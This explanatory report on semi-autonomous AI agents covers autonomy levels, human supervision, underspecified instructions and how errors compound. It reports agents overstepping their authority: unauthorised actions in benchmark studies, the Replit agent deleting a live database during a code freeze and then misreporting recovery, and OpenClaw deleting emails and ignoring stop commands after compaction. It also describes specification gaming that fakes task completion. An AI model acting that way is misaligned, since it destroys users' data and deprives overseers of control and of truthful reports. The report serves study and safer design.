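# Semi-autonomous AI agents: acting on general instructions, and the conditions for restricted deployment

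## What a semi-autonomous agent is and how it differs from a step-by-step tool

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software and uses the result to choose the next. A semi-autonomous agent does this to pursue a goal a person has stated in general terms. People limit what it may access, and they approve, watch or stop some of its actions. Programmers use such agents to find and fix bugs in code, companies use them to process documents and answer customers, and office workers use them to schedule meetings. Most current agents run on large language models (LLMs), which produce text in response to text.

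Lassiter and Bent found in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that researchers have used the word "agent" in different ways since the 1970s and still have no standard definition. They contrast definitions from two leading developers. OpenAI focuses on what the user gets, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic focuses on who controls the steps, describing systems in which the LLM directs its own process and use of tools. A program that follows a fixed script could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Users can be confused about agents too. In an experiment Lassiter and Bent cite, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, and hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

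A workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treated the difference between agents and tools as one of degree. Systems become more "agentic" as they pursue more complex goals in more complex environments, plan and adapt independently, and act directly. Software that carries out a cyber intrusion is more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker, even if both contain the same knowledge.

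### The working cycle and the parts of an agent

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it runs a loop: it plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome, and repeats. They caution that saying an agent "plans" means only that it produces output people would associate with planning if it came from a human.

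An example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a coding agent, makes the loop concrete. A user types "fix the failing tests", where tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. The agent might then:

1. run the tests to find out which ones fail;
2. read the error messages;
3. search for the relevant source files;
4. read those files;
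5. edit them;
6. run the tests again.

The user named none of these steps and could not easily have done so, because the right file to open depends on an error message that appears only after the first step. If a test still fails at the end, the agent starts another round from the new error message, and a long task can take dozens of actions. According to Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building effective agents*, the cycle usually ends when the task is complete, but developers often add a stopping condition such as a maximum number of rounds.

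A semi-autonomous agent combines a model, instructions, memory and tools. The model interprets the request and produces the next step. The instructions are natural-language text that sets out the agent's role and limits, along with the user's request. Memory carries information from one step or session to the next, but some detail can be lost. For example, when a Claude Code session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which may leave out detailed instructions from the beginning. An LLM alone can only answer in text, so the agent needs tools, which are functions that let it act outside the conversation, such as by searching files, updating a database or making a payment.

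The last part is the harness, the software around the model that translates its output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. Reid and colleagues call the software that adds tools and memory the "scaffold", but "harness" commonly covers both. Developers can also use the harness to enforce limits and keep records. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists access controls, human approvals and logging among the usual components of an agent, alongside the model and its tools. Limits enforced in the harness are more reliable than written instructions, because a model may fail to follow an instruction not to delete files but cannot delete them if the harness provides no way to do so.

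### Single commands, fixed workflows and agents

A step-by-step tool carries out one specified operation each time a person asks for it. For example, a program runs the tests and prints the errors, and the programmer reads them and decides what to do next. The operation can be difficult, such as when a chatbot summarises a document that someone pastes in, but the chatbot stops after that one task and the person decides what to do with the summary.

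A workflow falls between a single command and an agent. Software links several operations, some involving an LLM, along a path that programmers wrote in advance. The model may do skilled work at each step, but programmers decide which steps exist. Anthropic gives the example of one call to a model that writes marketing copy and another that translates it, with an optional automatic check in between. Another common design sorts customers' messages and sends refund requests and technical questions down different branches.

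In the failing-tests example, programmers could build a workflow that runs the tests, gives the model the first error and the file named in it, applies the model's correction, reruns the tests and stops. This works if the fault is in that file, but the workflow has no step for checking a configuration file somewhere else. An agent can check there because it chooses its own steps, which also means it can open and change files that nobody had in mind when they made the request.

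That flexibility makes agents less predictable. The developer of a workflow can list its paths before anyone uses it and test each one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that no such list exists for an agent, because the purpose of an agent is to work without step-by-step instructions. Anthropic accordingly advised developers to choose the simplest design that works. It recommended agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warned of higher costs and compounding errors.

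IMDA describes most agents in companies as hybrids that combine fixed rules with some autonomy. When Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in 2026, they found that most customer-facing agents were tightly limited. Some, for instance, answered queries from a handbook of standard procedures and declined to answer when they found no relevant source. Older systems such as chess engines and self-driving cars also have this loop. LLM agents, however, accept requests in ordinary language across a wide range of tasks, so the person making the request can leave far more unsaid.

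### Action space and autonomy

Two agents with the same parts can differ greatly in what they can do and in how much they decide for themselves. IMDA calls the first an agent's action space, meaning the range of actions it can take given its tools and its permissions on those tools. It calls the second autonomy, the degree to which the agent can decide how to act toward a goal.

An agent's action space depends on which systems it can reach and whether it can write to them or only read from them. An agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, can affect nothing outside it. Others can reach the organisation's databases or the services of outside companies. "Computer use" agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, have an unusually large action space because they do not need a purpose-built connection to each program.

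Autonomy, in IMDA's account, has two sources. One is the instructions: an agent with a detailed operating procedure has few decisions left to make, while an agent with orders to use its own judgment can define its own plan. The other is human involvement, for which IMDA gives four degrees:

- a person reviews and approves every action;
- a person approves significant steps, such as any write to a database, and can take over at any time;
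- a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, or steps in after a failure;
- a person approves nothing during the task, though someone may audit the actions afterwards.

An agent can have autonomy because its instructions are general or because nobody has to approve its actions. These two sources can vary independently, and the word "autonomous" doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose one agent handles refunds by following a ten-page procedure, and nobody approves its decisions. Another is told to "sort out this customer's problem" but needs a person's consent before each action. The refund agent will go wrong mainly in cases the procedure doesn't cover, and no one will catch its errors. Whether the second agent goes wrong depends almost entirely on how carefully the person checks each action before consenting. Adding an approver would therefore change how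 the refund agent works substantially, while giving the second agent a more detailed procedure would make little difference.

Action space and autonomy can also vary independently. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses "agency" for roughly what IMDA calls action space. Its scale runs from a model that only reasons over supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources and writes that are easy to undo, up to final submissions and payments. The paper's examples come from public administration. An agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal page has high autonomy, but it cannot alter any official record. By contrast, what the paper calls a "supertool" can update records and send formal notices, but an official triggers every step.

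Safin and Balta argue that the two dimensions are still linked in practice. The more an agent does without people, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its action space has to shrink to what the model can handle reliably alone. This reasoning is plausible, but it is a qualitative sketch, and they don't measure how fast the action space should shrink as autonomy increases. They also usefully point out that reversibility depends on the action and how hard it is to undo, so a manager's approval doesn't make a payment easier to recover.

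### Scales of autonomy

Several publications divide autonomy into levels. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for federal employees, illustrates four levels with the task of scheduling a meeting. At Level 1, "assistive", software suggests times, and a person picks one and sends the invitations. At Level 2, "semi-autonomous", the system proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval. At Level 3, "high autonomy", a person writes "Schedule a meeting with Marc, Lisa, and Darren next week", and the system books it under permissions it already holds, logs what it did and notifies the user. At Level 4, "adaptive autonomy", the system keeps monitoring the participants' calendars, proposes or makes changes within set constraints, and refers exceptions to a person.

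Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 removes the approval step and expands the range of actions the system can take, since it now sends invitations as well as drafting them. Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 instead adds initiative, since the system acts when a calendar changes, without a new request.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. It classifies agents only by the user's role, and illustrates five such roles with the same request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

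| The user's role | Division of work | The research request at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent helps on demand and carries out its own suggestions only after approval | The user finds reports and data; the agent suggests search terms, summarises and completes lines of code |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit the plan or take over any part | The user keeps the hypotheses and data analysis and hands over the reading |
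| Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for preferences and direction; the user requests changes but may have no direct way to take over | The agent asks which literature to explore and checks its references with the user |
| Approver | The agent works alone except for obstacles, missing passwords and consequential actions | The agent picks the datasets, asks for an access key and seeks a yes or no on the format |
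| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read logs and shut it down | The agent delivers a finished report |

The difference between a user who acts as a consultant and one who acts as an approver is easy to miss. When formatting a report, an agent asks a consultant what the report should look like, but asks an approver to confirm bullet points. The user can refuse in either role, but an approver is judging a choice the agent has already made.

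Canada's levels don't follow the same order as these roles. The Level 4 scheduler refers exceptions to a person, so it resembles an agent with an approver. The Level 3 scheduler books the meeting and reports afterwards, so its user is closer to an observer, even though Canada ranks it lower.

Sources also disagree about what "semi-autonomous" means. Canada applies it to a system that drafts an invitation and waits, and places systems that act on a high-level instruction one level higher. Feng and colleagues use "semi-autonomously" for a capable agent that seeks and incorporates its user's feedback at regular intervals, which could describe a system that does a great deal between consultations.

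In this report, a semi-autonomous agent is one that chooses its own steps toward a stated goal, within set limits and under partial human supervision. Canada's Level 3 scheduler clearly fits this definition, despite its label, and so does the Level 4 scheduler. The Level 2 scheduler is borderline. It is a step-by-step tool if it takes the first free slot and fills in a template, but it chooses its own steps if it searches three people's messages for travel plans and picks a room before asking for approval. Among the five roles, an agent with a collaborator, consultant or approver fits the definition. An agent with an operator behaves mostly like a step-by-step tool. An agent with an observer barely fits, and no longer does once nobody reads the logs.

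### Why autonomy is a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that a more capable model does not automatically make an agent more autonomous. Their research example supports this, because the model, tools and environment stay the same in all five versions and only the user's role changes. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can have high autonomy if its job is simple and well defined, such as running calculations in the background.

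Commercial products already work this way. A user of Claude Code can switch the same agent between modes with a keystroke. In plan mode, it explores and proposes a plan without editing the source files. In manual mode, it asks before each file edit or command. Another mode lets it edit files freely but still requires consent for most other commands. In auto mode, a separate classifier program reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode by default, so unless the user switches modes, the classifier reviews actions that the user would review in manual mode.

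Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, observe that an employee may be fully able to do a task alone and still need approval for it. They therefore assess agents at ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work, on separate five-point scales for capability and permission. Capability sets the upper limit on permission. Reviewers then lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether the actions are reversible and who would be accountable. Each level has an informal name describing the human's role: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". At "instructions on" the agent only advises, at "eyes on" it acts under supervision, and at "mind on" people set goals and constraints but no longer approve individual actions. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at "eyes on"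 or below, and report that their company deliberately kept a highly capable data-engineering agent below the level its abilities would have allowed.

The separation is not entirely clean, however. Feng and colleagues propose to measure an agent's level by running it alone on a set of tasks and then adding human help until it reaches a required success rate. This measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its capability, whatever its designers intended. Feng and colleagues also concede that the nominal level can mislead, because an agent that needs only a click of approval poses similar risks to one that does the same task unaided.

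A single scale may also be too coarse for what users want. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of people's preferences about agents, participants judged separately how much work an agent should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the agent should lead, and who should make the final decision. Some wanted to keep part of an activity because they valued doing it, whether or not they trusted the agent. The study favours settings that users can adjust for each task or stage of a task over one fixed level for the whole agent.

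### Supervision in the loop and on the loop

Writing about the supervision of agents mostly uses the term "human in the loop", but with several meanings. The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines defined it as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system" and acknowledged that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable, according to *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin. Under this definition, a person would have dozens of opportunities to intervene when an agent takes dozens of actions to repair one fault.

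*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of how programmers set up such loops, uses a narrower meaning that suits agents better. With a human in the loop, a person approves each consequential action before it runs. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds while a person monitors alerts or a dashboard and intervenes in exceptional cases. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts alone with occasional guidance.

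*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI drives the process and brings in a person selectively. By that definition, many systems called human-in-the-loop really have an "AI in the loop", meaning that a person makes the decisions and the software supplies information or recommendations. Canada's Level 1 scheduler, which suggests times and leaves the rest to its user, would have an AI in the loop. Readers therefore learn little from a company's promise of "a human in the loop" unless the company specifies which actions wait for a person.

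The most useful way to distinguish kinds of supervision is by what happens when the person does nothing. Under in-the-loop supervision, the agent stops at a checkpoint and cannot continue until a person or a separate check approves. Under on-the-loop supervision, the action goes ahead unless the person intervenes. One agent can work under both, with a person watching its routine steps and approving its payments. Safin and Balta also distinguish pauses by who triggers them. They use "checkpoint" for a pause at a fixed place in the work, however confident the agent is, and "escalation" for a pause the agent starts itself because a case is ambiguous or outside its scope. Escalation saves the supervisor's time but depends on the agent recognising its own limits.

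The phrase also combines three older roles. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where human responses are used to train the model further. With an AI agent, all three roles can fall to the ordinary user, who also has a stake in the outcome. Someone who asks an agent to set up a meeting with Darren next week wants the invitation sent, but also has to notice if the agent picks the wrong Darren.

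## How an agent turns a general instruction into actions

Suppose an accounts office gives an agent access to its accounting software, shared inbox and online banking, and tells it to "clear this month's overdue supplier invoices". A clerk who has worked there for a year would know what this means, but the agent has to work it out from the wording, what it finds in those systems and what its model learned in training.

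Researchers call an instruction like this underspecified. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of coding agents, defines an underspecified instruction as one that lacks information an expert would need to produce a successful solution. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three things an instruction can leave out: which operation to perform, what to perform it on, and how broad or destructive it may be. The invoice instruction omits some of each, as well as when to stop.

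### Filling in the invoice instruction

The agent first searches the accounting software for unpaid invoices. "This month's overdue" invoices could mean those that suppliers sent this month and are already late, those that fell due this month, or all those that are late today, including a bill from March. Suppose searches for these three groups return 4, 31 and 52 invoices, and the agent picks the 31 that fell due this month.

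Next the agent has to decide what clearing each invoice involves, which is usually paying it. But one of the 31 invoices duplicates another, one is for goods that never arrived, and the office has already paid a third without recording the payment. The agent should cancel the duplicate, dispute the invoice for the missing goods and match the old payment to its invoice. If it takes "clear" to mean "pay", it will send money for all three.

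The agent also needs authority to pay. The bank accepts payments from the agent's login, but that doesn't show that the office has authorised them. The office handbook, which the agent has never opened, might require a manager's signature for payments above £5,000. One supplier has emailed new bank details, which a clerk would check by phone because fraudsters send such emails. The instruction doesn't mention the signature or the phone call.

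Finally, the agent has to determine when the job is done. It could stop when it has sent the payments, when the bank confirms them or when the overdue list is empty. If a supplier doesn't reply about the missing delivery, the agent could wait, send a reminder every day or report the invoice as unresolved.

At each of these points the agent can look up the answer, ask someone or guess. For example, last month's payments may show which invoices the office usually includes. Guesses are dangerous partly because they are hard to notice afterwards. If a manager meant 52 invoices but the agent pays 31 and reports "all overdue invoices cleared", the manager has no reason to check.

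### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is misreading the goal, as when the agent pays the duplicate invoice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes misinterpreted intent as a common risk when tasks are ambiguous or poorly defined. More information usually fixes the problem, whether the user supplies it at the start or the agent asks for it.

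In specification gaming, the agent satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. In the guidance's example, an agent that must maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a reboot. The invoice agent could empty the overdue list by marking every invoice as disputed or by moving the due dates to next year. No supplier would receive any money, but a manager who checked only the number of overdue invoices would see zero. Explaining which invoices to include wouldn't prevent this. The office needs a measure of success that is harder to satisfy by accident or by shortcut, such as payments confirmed by the bank.

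An agent can also understand the goal and achieve it by means that nobody authorised. If the current account runs low, the invoice agent might move money from a savings account, or it might search a director's mailbox for a missing approval. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that exceed their authority with no attacker involved, simply because the extra access looks useful. It distinguishes four ways of doing so, which for the invoice agent might be:

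- reading data outside its limits, such as payroll records;
- using a tool it should not use, such as a director's login;
- widening the task, by paying next month's invoices too;
- continuing after the work should have ended, by sending more payments the following week.

It is hard to say exactly where an agent's authority ends. When someone asks a banking agent to "check my balance", for instance, *OverAct* (2026) counts any tool the agent uses beyond those the words strictly require, but notes that users may want some of this extra tool use. The accounts office would probably be glad if the agent opened the delivery records to check that goods had arrived, even though nobody mentioned those records. A better test is whether the office would have objected if the agent had asked first, but the agent can't always tell that from the instruction.

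The last failure is losing an earlier restriction. Suppose the office adds "show me the list before you pay anything", and the agent then reads 300 emails to trace missing deliveries. The conversation becomes so long that the harness summarises it, a step known as compaction. If the summary records the goal and the progress but omits the restriction, the agent will carry on as though nobody had set it.

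### How often agents ask and how often they guess

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether asking questions helps agents when an instruction lacks detail. They took 500 real bug reports that human reviewers had judged complete, and used a language model to write shorter versions without details such as error messages. Agents then tried to fix the bugs with the full report, with the short report alone, or with the short report and a simulated user who knew the full one. In the last condition, the agent had to ask the user questions.

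All six models fixed more bugs when they asked questions than when they worked from the short report alone, with success rates up to 74% higher. They still fixed fewer bugs than with the full report. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89% of its full-report success rate, while Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 54%.

When asking was optional, however, most models rarely did it. In a separate test, the agents received either a full or a short report and could ask questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the short reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked none on 81%, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all. Stronger encouragement to ask reduced Claude Sonnet 4's share to 18% but had no effect on Qwen. It made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask on most of the short reports, but also on 36% of the full ones, which needed no clarification.

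Good questions also depended on doing some work first. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find in it, averaging about four questions per task. When the researchers required Qwen to ask questions, it asked about six, including some it could have answered from the code. An invoice agent could similarly check last month's payments before asking whether to include the bill from March. These models are now old, and the simulated user always answered promptly, so the exact figures may not apply to an office today.

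Ji and colleagues studied tasks in which an agent's wrong guess can destroy something, whereas a wrong guess in a coding test produces a failed repair. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old versions of code or rolling back a software release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked without human approval, and a program compared the system before and after each run to see what had changed.

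The five combinations of model and harness asked a clarifying question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. They changed the wrong thing, or more than the task required, in 27% to 46% of all runs and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted at all. (The paper's abstract gives the higher figures as shares of all runs, but its results contradict this.) Many of the instructions were deliberately vague and two of the three models were small, so agents in ordinary use should make these errors less often.

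When the instruction named the exact object to change, agents that acted made the right change and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. When it used a vague description that could fit several objects, such as "the old one", that figure fell to 8.6%. The possible damage hardly affected whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or live ones.

Agents also asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the stakes increased. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is missing, the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, whereas a dangerous action doesn't by itself give it anything to ask about. If this carries over to accounts work, an agent that finds two suppliers called Harris may well ask which one to pay, yet send £80,000 to the only supplier called Okafor without asking.

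The harness also affects how often an agent asks the user questions. The same OpenAI model asked questions in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's own harness, Codex, but in 10.5% under another harness, OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues conjecture that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference, but they did not test this separately.

### When agents exceed their authority

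Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that more recent models still overstep. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's instructions, and built 286 tasks from them in areas such as travel, finance and office work. For each task, they specified in advance which actions the user had not authorised. The agent could take those actions in the test environment, but never needed them to finish the task. It could also ask a simulated user questions.

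Agents took at least one of these unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model and settings, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6% for the worst, which used GLM 5.3. In one run, a user asked an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash for a quarterly target figure from the agent's workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

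Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so completing a task did not show that an agent had stayed within its authority. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where an unauthorised action would cause direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

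Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest, and the gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevented oversteps, because the agents chose when to ask, and an obvious limit could both prompt a question and be easier to respect.

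Every task included some pressure to overstep, so the overall rate of 19.2% is not an estimate for everyday work. However, the count covers only the actions that Zhang and colleagues specified in advance, so it misses any others.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs software from plain-language requests. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should make no changes. According to SFist (2025), he had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the app's live database anyway.

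The company's own account, published by SaaStr, puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and reports that the agent ran the destructive commands after its database searches came back empty. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, which he later restored. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reproduces his posts from those days, including a complaint that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he wrote that nobody could enforce one.

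It's less clear how often Lemkin had repeated the order. SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin saying he told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this", but places the remark beside his complaint that it had invented thousands of fictional people. In both accounts, he had forbidden changes without his permission.

Much of the coverage quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". A model generates such an explanation afterwards, in reply to a question, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong. The system's layout explains more. Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app, according to heise online's news report *Artificial intelligence*, so an agent doing routine development could reach real data. Lemkin said that the app was only a demonstration, although he had lost about 100 hours of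 work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones and add a mode for planning without making changes. SaaStr welcomed both measures but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

### The OpenClaw inbox

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked it to check her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

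The agent began deleting emails without Yue's approval. From her phone, she first asked what it was doing, then told it three times in three minutes to stop, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept going until she ran to the computer. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. But the commands visible in Yue's screenshot covered only older emails that weren't on a list to keep.

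The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the summary lost her original instruction. She called trusting the agent a "rookie mistake", but a test on a small inbox could not have revealed a fault that appears only in long conversations.

### How a summary can remove a restriction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restaged the incident in *Lost in Context Compaction* to test whether Yue's explanation was plausible. They gave an agent a large inbox, asked for suggested deletions and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Once the conversation was long enough, the software summarised it, and a scripted user then sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletion.

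In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The compaction summary kept the restriction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those, and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the restriction. When the user restated the restriction after compaction, unauthorised deletions fell to 13 sessions out of 100.

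*The Missing Boundary* (2026) also found that the trouble came from losing the user's limits rather than from shortening the conversation. It compared a full record, a summary that kept the limits and a summary that omitted them. Agents never went out of control with the full record or the summary that kept the limits, but went out of control much more often with the summary that omitted them.

This is more encouraging than what Wang and colleagues found when they restated the rule, perhaps because a bad summary can also change the task. In one of their sessions, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had only asked for suggestions. Repeating the restriction to an agent with that summary gives it two conflicting instructions.

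Summaries seem especially likely to lose this kind of instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and coding agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover what to build from its own files, but a user's "don't do this yet" may exist only in the conversation. The problem rarely shows up in benchmarks, because most set a fixed goal and have no user adding conditions along the way.

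### What better instructions can fix

A more complete instruction would remove most of the guesswork from the invoice task:

> List the supplier invoices that fell due between 1 and 30 November and are still unpaid. Check each against its purchase order and delivery note. Send me the list, with the amount and bank account for each, and wait for my reply. Pay only the invoices I approve, and only to bank details already on file. If an invoice doesn't match its records, leave it unpaid and tell me why. Stop after the last approved payment, or if the bank rejects two payments.

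Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that teams settle such details before building an agent. The team would state the goal in operational terms, define success, and specify what should make the agent stop, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts. Arora and colleagues warn that an agent without a stopping condition may keep trying. They also sort actions into those the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it must never take. In the invoice task, the agent might be allowed to read delivery records alone and to propose payments, but forbidden to change a supplier's bank details. The researchers developed the scheme with two experienced practitioners but have not yet tested it on working systems.

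The best evidence for adding detail to an instruction comes from UnderspecBench, where naming the exact target helped. Even with the target named, agents exceeded the proper scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. Some of those instructions were still vague about the action, so this isn't the failure rate for fully specified instructions.

Instructions can also be too detailed. A manager who wrote down how to treat every possible invoice would have done much of the work of designing a fixed workflow, and might then be better off using one. The aim is to specify what to do at the few points where a wrong guess would cause serious problems, and leave the agent to work out the rest.

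If an agent shows its plan before acting, a manager can quickly spot a misreading, such as a list of 31 invoices instead of 52. But Lemkin and Yue had both asked to see proposals before any action, and their agents acted without waiting. A harness that blocks payments until someone replies enforces the wait even if the agent ignores a written request for a plan.

The wording of a restriction modestly affects whether it survives compaction. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, summaries kept 9.1% of plainly worded restrictions, and 24.1% of those that the user called important and said applied for the rest of the session. Restrictions also survived more often when users repeated them or gave them late in the conversation.

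Keeping the restrictions in a separate list worked far better. Wang and colleagues used a small model to copy each restriction from the user's messages into the list, which the software attached to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of restrictions, and in multiple-choice tests the model then chose the permitted action 93% to 96% of the time.

An agent will sometimes violate a restriction, because an instruction affects its actions only through the model's next output. The model processes the restriction along with the goal, emails, error messages and everything else in the conversation, and nothing in that process forces the output to comply. Better training can make violations rarer and clearer wording can remove ambiguity, but neither makes violations impossible. An accounts office that tells its agent to "pay nothing above £5,000" can rely on that limit only if the bank also refuses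 larger payments from the agent's login.

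## How errors build up over many steps

An agent that pays 31 invoices might take several hundred actions, including searches, comparisons, emails and payments. It can get nearly all of them right and still fail by sending a single payment to a fraudster's account. An agent therefore needs a much lower error rate per step to complete long tasks as reliably as short ones.

### The simplest model

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happens at the other steps, and that the task succeeds only if every step does. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete about 90% of 10-step tasks, 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

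| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

To complete 99% of 100-step tasks, an agent can make only about one error in every 10,000 steps. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can take ten times as many steps with almost the same chance of success.

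### How real agents differ from the model

Agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, as when a coding agent sees that a test still fails and revises its code. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 that looked up a customer using an email address it had made up. When the search failed, it tried other details. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but fixes half of them before they do any harm, its effective error rate falls to 0.5% per step, and its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 61%. But agents usually need some visible sign of trouble to fix an error, and a payment to the wrong supplier can go through without one.

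Errors also tend to occur together. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in ten and gets 10% of the steps in that task wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 90% of 100-step tasks, rather than the 37% it would complete if errors were independent. For a given error rate, clustering therefore makes whole tasks more likely to succeed. But the clustered errors have a common cause, so running the agent again on the same task, or asking a similar model to check the result, may only reproduce the misunderstanding.

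An early false belief can also make every later step wrong. Ritchie and colleagues at the data company Surge AI tested agents on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated seller of computer parts. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from Vortex Labs. Three models searched for "Vortex Labs", but the database spelled the name "VortexLabs", so the search returned nothing. They concluded that the shop didn't stock the cards and told the customer so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name.

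The three agents' later steps were reasonable if the shop really had no such cards, so a reviewer who looked at each step separately would have found nothing wrong. The Replit agent had likewise run its destructive commands after its searches came back empty. In both cases, the useful check was whether an empty result meant that the data didn't exist.

### What checkpoints can do

Checkpoints limit how many later steps an error can affect. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step of a 100-step task right. Without checks, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. Now suppose the agent stops every ten steps for a check that finds and corrects 80% of the blocks containing an error. About 9.6% of the ten-step blocks are faulty and the check misses a fifth of those, so about 1.9% of blocks still contain an error. The chance that all ten blocks end up correct is 0.981^10, or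 about 82%, which means the checks reduce the chance of an uncorrected error to about 18%. If they caught only half of the faulty blocks, that chance would be 39%.

This calculation assumes that:

- errors are independent, both within and between blocks;
- the check is equally good at every block, however many it has already passed;
- a correction fixes everything wrong in the block and adds no new errors;
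- the harm is still reversible when the check takes place.

The last assumption fails if the agent has already paid a fraudster by step 7. The second assumption is doubtful for human reviewers, who may check the tenth block less carefully than the first.

Under the same assumptions, a single check at the end would do better. If it found and corrected 80% of faulty 100-step tasks, the chance of an uncorrected error would be a fifth of 63%, or 13%. In practice, though, finding and repairing every mistake in 100 steps is much harder than in ten. If we assume instead that a reviewer catches 80% of individual errors, wherever they occur, the chance of an uncorrected error is 18% whether the checks are frequent or not.

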